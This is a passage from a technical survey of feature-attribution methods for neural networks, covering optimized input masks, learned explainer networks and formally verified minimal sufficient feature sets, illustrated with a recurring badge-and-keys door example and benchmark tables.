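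Their remedies make these patterns harder to draw. The optimizer works on a coarse grid, and the enlarged mask is itself blurred. At every step the image also shifts by a few pixels relative to the mask, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment stops working. Finally, they add a smoothness penalty,

$$\lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta, \qquad \beta = 3,$$

where $\nabla m(u)$ holds the differences between the mask at position $u$ and at its neighbours. The exponent makes sharp edges expensive. A jump from 0 to 1 in one step costs 1, while the same rise in four equal steps costs $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$.

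To check that the masks did not merely exploit the blur, Fong and Vedaldi turned them into simple binary shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with blur, a constant colour or noise. The network's output fell quickly under all three. Because the masks had been optimized using only blur, this is reasonable evidence that they mark regions that matter. For one image labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask unexpectedly covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that the training images for this class show more spoons than jars. The method failed on very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on mask size and smoothness.

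### Where gradient descent stalls

The door shows how gradient descent can miss the best mask. The preservation loss is

$$-m_1(m_2 + m_3 - m_2 m_3) + 0.2\,(m_1 + m_2 + m_3).$$

Gradient descent starts from the complete input, $m = (1,1,1)$. Lowering the badge's mask value, $m_1$, would raise the loss, so it stays at 1. Lowering either key's mask value reduces the loss at the same rate, so gradient descent lowers both together. When both equal $s$, the loss is $s^2 - 1.6s + 0.2$, which is smallest at $s = 0.8$. The search stops there because the slope for each key is zero.

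| Mask | Output | Mask size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | −0.40 |
| (1, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.96 | 2.6 | −0.44 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | −0.60 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stalled mask is worse than the best one, and it could mislead a reader into thinking that the door needs both keys. The search can easily leave this mask. Raising one key's value by a small amount $t$ and lowering the other's by the same amount changes the loss by $-t^2$, so any slight difference between the two values leads the search to the best mask. Starting with all three values at 0.1 causes a problem that is harder to fix. The search then lowers all three values until it reaches the empty mask, where no small step reduces the loss.

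*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020) introduced I-GOS, a method meant to improve the direction of each step. I-GOS uses the deletion version, where the fully blurred image is already known to give a very low output. It replaces the gradient of $f$ at the current mask with the average of the gradients at about 20 points along the straight line from that mask to the fully blurred image. It still uses the ordinary gradients of the penalties. For the door at $(1,1,1)$, the ordinary gradient of $f$ is $(1,0,0)$, while the average along the line to $(0,0,0)$ is $(2/3, 1/6, 1/6)$, which gives the keys nonzero weight. I-GOS also tries several step lengths before each move, which lets it finish in 10 to 20 steps.

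The final loss is the most direct evidence of better optimization. Qi and colleagues ran both methods on the same objective with three settings of the penalty weights, and I-GOS reached a lower loss each time: 0.224 against 0.335, 0.374 against 0.486, and 0.610 against 0.679. It was also faster on the ResNet50 network, taking 6 seconds per image against 17. The deletion and insertion areas are for 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the VGG19 network. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

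| Mask grid | Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 2017 method | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| 224 × 224 | I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| 224 × 224 | I-GOS without smoothness penalty | 0.031 | 0.371 |
| 28 × 28 | 2017 method | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| 28 × 28 | I-GOS | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| 28 × 28 | I-GOS without smoothness penalty | 0.084 | 0.518 |

Dropping the smoothness penalty improves the deletion score, so that score alone would favour the resulting masks, but it makes the insertion score much worse, especially on the fine grid. This is expected if the masks fool the network, since removing the pixels they select destroys the prediction but showing only those pixels doesn't restore it.

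Qi and colleagues have no proof that I-GOS converges, and they report that it still sometimes stops at a local optimum. They also report that optimized masks usually work badly when the model gives the class a probability below 0.01 or misclassifies the image. Averaging the slopes along the line would not break the tie between the two keys in the door example, because their slopes are equal at every point.

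### Choosing a better start

The other way to avoid a bad stopping point is to start from a better place. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* applies this idea to a search that uses no gradients. It divides each image into 64 regions and looks for the order in which to reveal them. The usual greedy algorithm begins with a blank image and repeatedly adds the region that raises the output most. This algorithm also has trouble with the door example, because the door stays shut when the badge or any single key is added alone. Its first pick is therefore arbitrary, and only a search that tries pairs would measure the items' combined effect.

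The paper proposes two ways to initialize the greedy search. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups, runs the model on each group alone and on pairs of the best groups, and starts the greedy search from the most useful regions in the best group or pair. TRACE fixes the number of regions, $k$, and samples many masks of that size. It keeps the highest-scoring masks, makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round, and repeats.

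For CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model trained on captioned pictures, starting the greedy search from TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868 on images that the model classified correctly, and from 0.724 to 0.753 on a harder set. It also reduced the total number of model runs. Gains on other networks varied. On ResNet-101, TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848, while CoPAIR lowered it slightly to 0.839. On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR gave the highest insertion area, 0.704, compared with 0.668 without a special start. But the deletion area got worse in some of these tests. With TRACE, it rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 on CLIP RN101. The search scored masks only by how well they preserved the output, so it did not optimize the deletion score.

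The largest numbers come from a repair test on questions that two vision-language models had answered wrongly because they "saw" something that was not in the image. When shown only the regions in a single TRACE mask, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 255 of 270 questions correctly, and LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 288 of 300. With IGOS++, another optimized-mask method, they answered 196 and 211 correctly, even though any point along its insertion curve could be used. The search selects regions that make the corrected answer likely, so these results show that such regions nearly always exist, but they do not show why the model went wrong on the complete image.

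None of this tests whether a better starting point helps gradient descent on a mask of continuous values. The door example suggests it could, but I-GOS improved by taking better steps, and CoPAIR and TRACE improved by using a different kind of search.

### Fixing the area of the mask

Even with a better optimizer, one must still choose $\lambda$. The original loss adds up a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* argues that these quantities have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks found with different weights. In the paper, Fong, Vedaldi and Mandela Patrick therefore fix the share $a$ of the image that the mask may keep and maximize only the output. They repeat this for several areas, from 5 to 80 per cent, and report the smallest one at which the output reaches its original value. They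 call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation.

To hold the mask's area fixed during gradient descent, the paper sorts the mask values from smallest to largest and penalizes their squared distance from the ideal list, which is zeros followed by ones. If the mask should keep two of four pixels, the ideal list is 0, 0, 1, 1. The values 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.15 from this list. A mask of 0.5 everywhere has the correct total, but its squared distance is 1.0. The penalty therefore fixes the area and also pushes every value towards 0 or 1. The paper makes the penalty's weight as large as the computer's arithmetic allows, so its exact value hardly affects the result.

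The mask's construction also makes it smooth. Each value on a coarse grid produces a soft-edged disk, and each pixel of the full mask takes roughly the largest value among the disks that cover it. Ordinary blurring would smooth the mask too, but it would lower the values in small kept regions below 1.

In the door example, masks that keep one item give an output of 0 and the best masks that keep two give 1, so the answer is two items and there is no need to choose $\lambda$. The sorted penalty would also move the search away from $(1, 0.8, 0.8)$. One of the two equal values must come first in the sorted list, so the penalty pushes that key towards 0 and the other towards 1.

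The paper interprets an extremal mask as proof that no smaller mask could do as well. That would be true if the optimizer found the best mask for each area, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. A consistency check gives this interpretation some support. If the masks are good, the output should never fall as the permitted area grows towards the reported one, which held for 98.45 per cent of ImageNet validation images.

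The paper's main comparison with other methods is the pointing game, which measures how often the highest point of a map lies on the labelled object. With the VGG16 network on PASCAL VOC photographs, extremal perturbations scored 88.0 per cent, RISE 86.9 and Grad-CAM 86.6. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.4 and extremal perturbations 88.9. Grad-CAM also led with both networks on the COCO dataset. Because the game measures agreement with human labels, these results are evidence about plausibility more than faithfulness.

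The same optimization can mask a layer inside the network, where each channel responds to some learned pattern. In the paper's GoogLeNet experiment, keeping only 25 of 528 channels was enough to restore the class score for one image. Such a mask gives some information about the internal computation, although a channel is harder for people to interpret than a patch of an image.

### Filling the removed variables at random

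All of these masks depend on one fill. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, average over random fills instead. Keep the variables in a set $S$ at their actual values, draw the others from a chosen distribution, and call the result $y$. The expected distortion of $S$ is

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 \big(f(x) - f(y)\big)^2\right].$$

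The goal is to find the smallest set $S$ of input features whose distortion stays within a limit. The name "rate-distortion" comes from data compression, where "rate" is the size of the compressed file and "distortion" is the error after unpacking it. For a yes-or-no output, $S$ has a distortion of at most $(1-\delta)/2$ exactly when it keeps the prediction the same with probability at least $\delta$. Such a set is called $\delta$-relevant.

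Suppose that each removed item in the door example is present or absent with equal probability. If we keep only the badge, the door opens unless both keys are missing, so the prediction stays the same with probability 3/4 and the distortion is 1/8. If we fill the removed items with zeros instead, the door always stays shut. Keeping one key along with the badge reduces the distortion to zero under either fill.

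Since finding the smallest set exactly is intractable in general, Macdonald and colleagues go back to a mask with values between 0 and 1 and minimize $D(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$ by gradient descent. They call this method rate-distortion explanation, or RDE. Estimating $D$ by drawing random fills at every step could take a great many runs of the network. They avoid this by splitting the distortion into two parts:

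$$D(m) = \tfrac12\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(y)]\big)^2 + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}[f(y)].$$

Only the mean and variance of the output are needed, and RDE estimates both by passing means and variances through the network one layer at a time. A linear step is easy. The mean of each result is the weighted sum of the input means plus a constant, and if the inputs are uncorrelated, its variance is the sum of their variances times the squared weights. The next step in these networks, called a ReLU, sets negative values to zero. If its input has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of its output is

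$$\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ this is about 0.40. Passing only the mean through would give 0, so the variance has to travel along. The output of a ReLU is no longer normally distributed, but RDE treats it as if it were and continues to the next layer. One version also ignores correlations between units. A second version keeps an approximation of them, built from 30 directions in which the training images vary most.

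Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE against seven other methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad. They began with a random image, restored the true pixels in the order each method ranked them, and recorded how quickly the distortion fell. On MNIST, where their network had 99 per cent accuracy, the distortion fell fastest for RDE. For a handwritten six, RDE highlighted an area at the top of the digit that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. On STL-10, a set of colour photographs, they used a VGG-16 network with 93.5 per cent accuracy. RDE had the lowest distortion only while few pixels had been restored, and other methods reached lower distortions once more were restored. Macdonald and colleagues expected this, because RDE scores only a small number of pixels and is not designed to rank the rest.

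The test used 50 images from each dataset. It measured nearly the same quantity that RDE minimizes, which gave RDE an advantage over methods built for other purposes. RDE still lost its lead on larger sets of pixels, which suggests that it is best suited to short explanations.

### Masks for text

A word mask needs a different fill and a different idea of smoothness. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, replace masked words with padding, the filler tokens that language models learn to ignore during training. Their method, MaRC, combines preservation and deletion in one objective:

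$$\min_m \; -\log f(m) + \log f(1 - m) + \alpha \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\right)^2 + \Omega.$$

The first term penalizes masks whose kept words don't support the label, and the second penalizes masks whose removed words do. The third penalizes long explanations. The last term, $\Omega$, favours unbroken passages because readers need context to interpret a word like "good", which means something else after "not". Each word has a weight that spreads to its neighbours, and the optimizer also learns how far. Wider spreads lower the loss, but the optimizer can still produce a sharp boundary where one fits better.

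Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on movie reviews with a BERT classifier. They used DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) scores, averaged over many cut-offs. The last column shows how well the selected passages match those that human annotators marked.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.163 |
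| MaRC without the deletion term | 0.052 | 0.304 | 0.123 |
| MaRC without $\Omega$ | 0.036 | 0.535 | 0.091 |
| LIME | 0.047 | 0.496 | 0.076 |
| Shapley value sampling | −0.015 | 0.728 | 0.079 |

The deletion term accounts for much of the comprehensiveness score. The reward for unbroken passages nearly doubles the agreement with human annotators but slightly lowers comprehensiveness, so it mainly makes the explanation more plausible. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and records how the output changes, performs clearly better on both faithfulness scores. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that this procedure closely resembles how the scores are computed.

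They also ran MaRC on 500 ImageNet photographs, where it had better sufficiency than the 2017 method on both networks they tried (0.196 against 0.260 on ResNet-101, where lower is better). For one image of an animal, the mask changed with the output they explained. When they explained the probability of the animal's class, which rises when other classes score lower, the mask kept only the head and tail, which distinguish this animal from similar ones. When they relied mainly on the class's own score, the mask covered all the parts that indicate the animal.

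### Networks that output the explanation

MaRC runs the network hundreds of times to explain a single review, which takes two to three minutes. A learned explainer moves this work into training. A second network learns from many inputs how to choose variables, and can then explain a new input in one pass.

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced an early example called L2X. A selector network reads the input and picks $k$ variables. A predictor network $g$ receives only those, with zeros in place of the others, and tries to reproduce the output of $f$. Training adjusts both networks to maximize

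$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log g(y \mid x_S)\right],$$

where $x_S$ is the masked input and $y$ is a label drawn from the probabilities that $f$ assigns. Picking $k$ variables is a yes-or-no choice with no slope to follow, so during training L2X uses a softened random choice that gradient descent can adjust.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the aim of L2X as choosing the $k$ variables with the most mutual information with the output, which are those that most reduce uncertainty about it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this interpretation requires strong conditions. The model $f$ must give the true probabilities of the labels, and the predictor $g$ must give their true probabilities given the selected variables alone. Whether or not these conditions hold, L2X maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood that the selector and predictor together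 assign to the outputs of $f$ (*Explainability as statistical inference*, 2022), so training rewards the pair for predicting those outputs correctly, however it does so.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* builds on neural explanation masks, which apply the same idea to a whole mask. Qi and colleagues object that mask networks are difficult to train and that every model to be explained needs its own.

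Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train the classifier together with the mask network. The classifier receives each image twice, once complete and once with the masked parts replaced by noise of the same mean and spread as the image. The loss penalizes wrong labels on either version and differences between their internal representations. It also includes a smoothness penalty and a sparsity term that pushes mask values towards 0 or 1.

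Joint training reduces accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 70.2 per cent, while the jointly trained one scored 69.8 on complete images and 68.0 on masked ones. On the tiny images of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 75.5 per cent to 67.0 with masks. Compared with sliding a blank patch across the image and recording the change in output, the masks had almost the same insertion area (57.5 against 57.2 per cent) and a lower, and therefore better, deletion area (16.0 against 18.7). The masks were not very sparse, with an average value of about one half. The method explains a classifier trained jointly with the masks, so it cannot explain a network already in use.

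### When the selection gives away the answer

A selector that receives the whole input can encode the answer in its choice of variables. Suppose L2X may show only one item in the door example and replaces the rest with zeros. A selector that didn't encode the answer would always show the badge. The predictor would then output "open" whenever the badge is present, which is right for seven of the eight possible inputs. But if the selector shows the badge when the door opens and a missing item when it stays shut, the predictor receives either $(1,0,0)$ or $(0,0,0)$ and is right every time. A user would conclude that the badge alone determines the outcome, although the selector's choice also depends on the keys.

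*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that existing learned explainers can encode predictions in this way and can leave out variables, like the keys, that only determine which other variables matter. Its test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the variables. Because this predictor is not trained with the selector, it does not learn the code. In the door example, given only that a badge is present, it would assign "open" a probability of 3/4 rather than 1.

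The paper's own explainer, REAL-X, takes the same precaution during training. It first trains the predictor on random subsets and then trains the selector against it, so the two cannot learn a shared code. REAL-X was compared with L2X and another learned explainer, INVASE, on synthetic data, MNIST and chest X-rays. It found the variables that direct the computation in the synthetic data and had higher predictive performance under EVAL-X on the images. Radiologists also ranked the explanations for an enlarged heart. EVAL-X somewhat favours REAL-X because REAL-X is trained in a similar way, but the synthetic data provide independent support because the correct variables are known.

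EVAL-X measures how well the selected variables predict the label, but $f$ may use those variables differently. A more direct check for a fixed model is to fill in the unselected variables and run $f$ on the result. Since $f$ was not trained with the selector, the two cannot have learned a shared code, although a mask may still fool $f$ in the ways that Fong and Vedaldi found.

That check can't be used on the noise masks of Formby and colleagues, because their classifier learned from the masks it now receives. The classifier could infer what the mask network has already recognized from the edges between image and noise, much as the shape of the removed area revealed the class in the experiment by Rong and colleagues. Formby and colleagues don't test for this leak, so their claim that the visible regions are sufficient for the prediction still needs to be tested with a classifier trained on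 randomly masked images.

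## Finding the smallest set of features that fixes the prediction

A mask optimized with one fill may fail with another. A stricter kind of explanation is a set of input variables that, held at their current values, keeps the prediction the same whatever allowed values the others take. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, motivate this guarantee with a medical example. Suppose an explanation of a skin-disease model's diagnosis includes only the patient's lesions, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. The explanation is wrong and hides a bias. Requiring a proof that the lesions alone fix the diagnosis would expose the bias, because the proof would fail.

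### Sufficient, minimal and minimum-size sets

In this section $f(x)$ stands for the predicted class. A set $S$ of variables is sufficient if every allowed input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $S$ gets the same prediction:

$$z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x).$$

A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its variables would make it insufficient. It is minimum-size if no sufficient set has fewer variables. Every minimum-size set is minimal, but a minimal set can be larger than the minimum size.

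The door opens with the badge $x_1$ and at least one of the keys $x_2$ and $x_3$. Its only minimal sets, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, are both minimum-size, so this example doesn't show how minimal and minimum-size sets differ. If we add a master pass $x_4$ that opens the door by itself, and all four items are present, then $\{4\}$ is the only minimum-size set. The set $\{1,2\}$ is still minimal, because the door can shut if either item is dropped, but it is twice as large.

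For images, most researchers let each free pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The answer depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. If no change within $\varepsilon$ can alter the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient, and Wu and colleagues note that a useful explanation then requires a larger $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ allows more inputs, so a set that was sufficient may stop being so.

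### Deleting variables one at a time

VeriX, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, finds a minimal set by greedy deletion. It starts with every variable fixed at its actual value and goes through them in some order. For each one it calls a verifier, a program that either proves that the prediction cannot change or returns an input on which it does. If the remaining variables are still sufficient, the algorithm frees this one for good. Otherwise it keeps the variable in the explanation. On the original door the search runs like this:

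| Variable tested | Variables free during the test | Verifier's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | shuts at (0, 1, 1) | keep |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | always open | free |
| $x_3$ | $x_2$, $x_3$ | shuts at (1, 0, 0) | keep |

The result is $\{1,3\}$. Testing $x_3$ before $x_2$ would give $\{1,2\}$.

The result is always minimal if the verifier resolves every query. Each kept variable has a counterexample, an input that differs from the original only in that variable and those already freed, yet gets a different prediction. The algorithm never fixes a freed variable again, so the counterexample still holds at the end, and dropping the variable would break the guarantee. VeriX returns the set along with a counterexample for each variable in it.

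Greedy deletion can miss the minimum-size set because it never reverses a decision. In the example of the door with a master pass ($x_4$), if the search tests $x_4$ first, it frees $x_4$ because the badge and keys open the door without the pass. It then has to keep the badge and one key. If it tests $x_4$ last, it returns the smaller set $\{4\}$.

The order matters just as much on real networks. VeriX tests variables in order of a sensitivity score, while its successor VeriX+ ranks them by how far changing each one alone could lower the predicted class's score. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* compared the two orders on a small traffic-sign classifier with two hidden layers of ten units. The sets averaged 737 variables with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s. Since the network, the images and $\varepsilon$ were the same, many of the sets found with VeriX's order were far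 from minimum-size.

Each verifier call can also be slow, because verifying a neural network is NP-complete. VeriX+ makes fewer calls by trying to free a whole block of variables at once and splitting the block in half if the test fails.

### Sets that are probably sufficient

A guarantee against every allowed input can force a set to be large because of a few rare inputs. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study the weaker requirement behind the rate-distortion method, $\delta$-relevance, for functions of zeros and ones:

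$$P\big(f(y) = f(x) \,\big|\, y_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

where each variable outside $S$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. For the original door, fixing the badge alone again gives 3/4, against 1/2 for one key and 3/8 for nothing. At $\delta = 3/4$ the smallest set is therefore the badge alone. For any higher $\delta$, it is the badge and one key.

Their main question is whether a Boolean circuit, a function built from AND, OR and NOT, has a $\delta$-relevant set of at most $k$ variables for a given input. They prove that this problem is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete for every $\delta$ with $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases have some property. $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ contains the problems that would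 be in NP if a computer could solve any PP problem in one step, and "complete" means as hard as anything in the class. Here the proposed solution is a set $S$, and checking it means counting over all the ways to fill in the other variables. Neural networks with ReLU units can compute any Boolean circuit, so a method that worked for all such networks would also have to solve the problem for circuits.

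The counting is the easier part to relax, because it is hard only because the true probability can be extremely close to $\delta$. Random sampling works if we only need to distinguish a probability of at least $\delta$ from one below $\delta - \gamma$. Wäldchen and colleagues show that $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ samples, rounded up, give the right answer with probability at least 2/3. For $\gamma = 0.1$, that is 220 runs of the model, regardless of how many variables it has.

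Finding a good set to check is still hard. For any $\delta$ and $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even with the gap $\gamma$. Returning all $d$ variables always gives a size within a factor of $d$, so when $\alpha$ is close to 0, the theorem rules out even a slightly better guarantee.

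### The reduction from SAT

The proof shows that a good approximation algorithm would also solve SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. SAT asks whether some choice of zeros and ones makes a logical formula $\Phi$ true. Given a formula with $n$ variables, the proof builds the function

$$\Phi(w_1, \dots, w_n) \;\text{ OR }\; (v_1 \text{ AND } \dots \text{ AND } v_M), \qquad w_i = u_{i1} \text{ AND } \dots \text{ AND } u_{iq}.$$

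The input is all ones. The $v$ variables then make the output 1, whether or not anything satisfies $\Phi$.

Each variable of the formula has become a group of $q$ copies. Fixing all the copies in a group at 1 makes $w_i$ equal 1. Leaving them random almost always makes $w_i$ equal 0, because all $q$ copies are 1 with probability only $2^{-q}$. Choosing which groups to fix therefore amounts to choosing an assignment for $\Phi$.

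Suppose some assignment satisfies $\Phi$. Fixing the groups it sets to 1 takes at most $nq$ variables and keeps the output at 1 with probability at least $1 - n2^{-q}$. For ten variables with seven copies each, this bound is $1 - 10/128$, or about 0.92, so a set of at most 70 variables is enough for $\delta = 0.9$.

Now suppose no assignment satisfies $\Phi$. The output can be 1 only if every $v$ is 1, and each $v$ left random halves the chance of that. A relevant set must therefore fix nearly all $M$ of these variables. $M$ can be much larger than $nq$, as long as it grows only polynomially with $n$. The smallest relevant set then has at most $nq$ variables if $\Phi$ is satisfiable and nearly $M$ if it is not. An algorithm with the forbidden approximation guarantee could distinguish these cases and so solve SAT in polynomial time.

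### What the worst case leaves open

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis is worst-case and that people regularly solve NP-hard optimization problems in practice. Networks trained on photographs were not built to encode hard logic puzzles, and the theorem does not establish how often they produce hard cases. It describes how worst-case difficulty grows with $d$, not how difficult a particular image with 784 pixels is. It does imply that any method with a general guarantee needs some further assumption about the network or the input. The relaxed rate-distortion method of Macdonald and colleagues has no such guarantee.

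With full sufficiency, greedy deletion finds a minimal set, though not necessarily a minimum-size one, in $d$ checks, each of which may be slow. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, examine why this fails for $\delta$ below 1. Greedy deletion relies on monotonicity, which here means that fixing more variables never makes a set worse. But fixing more variables can lower the probability that the prediction holds. Take three switches, all on, and a function that is 0 when exactly one switch is off and 1 otherwise. With nothing fixed, the output stays at 1 with probability 5/8. Fixing one or two switches lowers this to 1/2, and fixing all three raises it to 1. At $\delta = 0.6$, greedy deletion starts with all three switches fixed and returns all three, because freeing any one lowers the probability to 1/2, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

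The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds even a minimal $\delta$-relevant set for neural networks. This holds even when the random values come from a fixed dataset. The paper also rules out polynomial-time approximation of the minimum-size set within any bounded factor, even if that dataset contains a single point.

It also has a positive result for sets that explain the model's predictions in general, which must preserve the prediction with probability $\delta$ on average over all inputs. Averaging restores monotonicity, so greedy deletion finds a minimal set in polynomial time when the inputs come from a fixed dataset. If the variables are also independent, a greedy search that adds variables finds a set within a constant factor of the minimum size. However, a set that usually suffices across a dataset doesn't explain an individual prediction, such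 as why the network labelled one photograph "robin".

### Verifying a smaller network

For full sufficiency, much of the recent progress has come from making verification easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) does this by replacing the network with a smaller one. The method merges units in the same layer that behave similarly on the allowed inputs, such as units whose outputs all stay close to 1. Merging introduces errors, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class that contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the feature set is sufficient for the original network too.

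If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient. The method then takes an input that changes the smaller network's prediction and runs the original network on it. If the original prediction changes as well, the variable under test must stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the merging caused the apparent failure, so the method splits some merged units and tests again. This step is called refinement. The paper illustrates it with a three-variable network that predicts class 2:

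| Network | Variables fixed | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| Merged | 2 and 3 | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| Merged | 3 | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| Refined | 3 | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

If the method runs to the end, it returns the same set as ordinary greedy deletion, so the only gain is in speed. Bassan and colleagues measured the speedup on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They also checked how often two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, returned sets that were sufficient. The reported times are averages per image.

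| Dataset | Deletion on the full network | With merging and refinement | Time saved | Anchors sufficient | SIS sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% | 3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% | 17% | 6% |

The saving matters most when time is short. With a limit of 100 seconds on MNIST, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, against 409 for ordinary deletion. They were larger when the level of merging was fixed, averaging 507 pixels with 10 per cent of the units kept, 286 with 50 per cent and 373 with 90 per cent. A very small network gives ranges too wide to free many pixels, and a nearly complete one takes too long to verify.

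Anchors, a later method from Ribeiro and colleagues, and SIS both look for nearly sufficient sets and test candidates by sampling, aiming for probable rather than guaranteed sufficiency. A set fails the verifier's check if even one input among infinitely many changes the prediction, so a set that preserves the prediction in 99.9 per cent of samples can still count as insufficient. The low percentages therefore show that a user who needs a guarantee cannot infer one from sampling, especially on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that the methods fail at their own task. Anchors is much faster, at about a second per image or less, while SIS took 323 seconds on MNIST, longer than the verified method.

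### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing variables one by one is slow, but freeing several together because each passed its own test is unsafe, as in the example of the door with two keys. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by adding up how much each variable could weaken the prediction.

Their method first computes linear bounds on the network's outputs. For each rival class $i$, these bounds give a margin $B_i$ by which the predicted class is sure to stay ahead when nothing changes. They also give a cost $c_{ij}$, the most that freeing variable $j$ could take from that margin. The method can safely free a whole set $A$ at once if

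$$\sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le B_i \quad \text{for every rival class } i.$$

Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem, like packing as many objects as possible without exceeding a weight limit. FAME greedily frees the variable whose largest share of any margin is smallest. In an example from the paper, the margins are 10 and 20, and three variables would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. FAME frees the third variable and then the first, which together use 5 of the 10 and 11 of the 20. Freeing the second as well would raise the first total to 12, above the margin of 10, so that variable stays fixed.

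The bounds are loose at first because they allow for changes to every variable. FAME tightens them by limiting how many variables may change at the same time, frees what it can, and repeats. Boumazouza and colleagues compared this with VeriX+ on four small networks:

| Network | VeriX+ set size | VeriX+ time | FAME set size | FAME time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
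| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave smaller sets on three. Its sets are minimal only relative to its loose bounds, so an exact verifier might still free more variables. VeriX+ aims for true minimality, but its sets were often larger, so minimality evidently guarantees little about size. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ on FAME's output, it removed about nine more variables from the sets for the MNIST convolutional network and fewer than one, on average, from the others.

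The experiments also included a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on CIFAR-10 images, with each of the 1,024 pixels as one variable. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only about 5 pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, so the explanation covers either 54 or 76 per cent of the image, depending on which average is used. ResNet-2B has only two residual blocks and was trained to resist small changes to the input, so it differs considerably from a standard image classifier.

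### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, the verifier often reaches its time limit without an answer. Ordinary deletion then keeps the variable being tested in the explanation to be safe, and the user can't tell it from one for which the verifier found a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* introduces FaVeX, an algorithm that can separate the variables into three groups instead. Invariant variables are those the verifier has proved free to change, counterfactual variables are those for which it found an input with a different prediction, and the rest are unknown.

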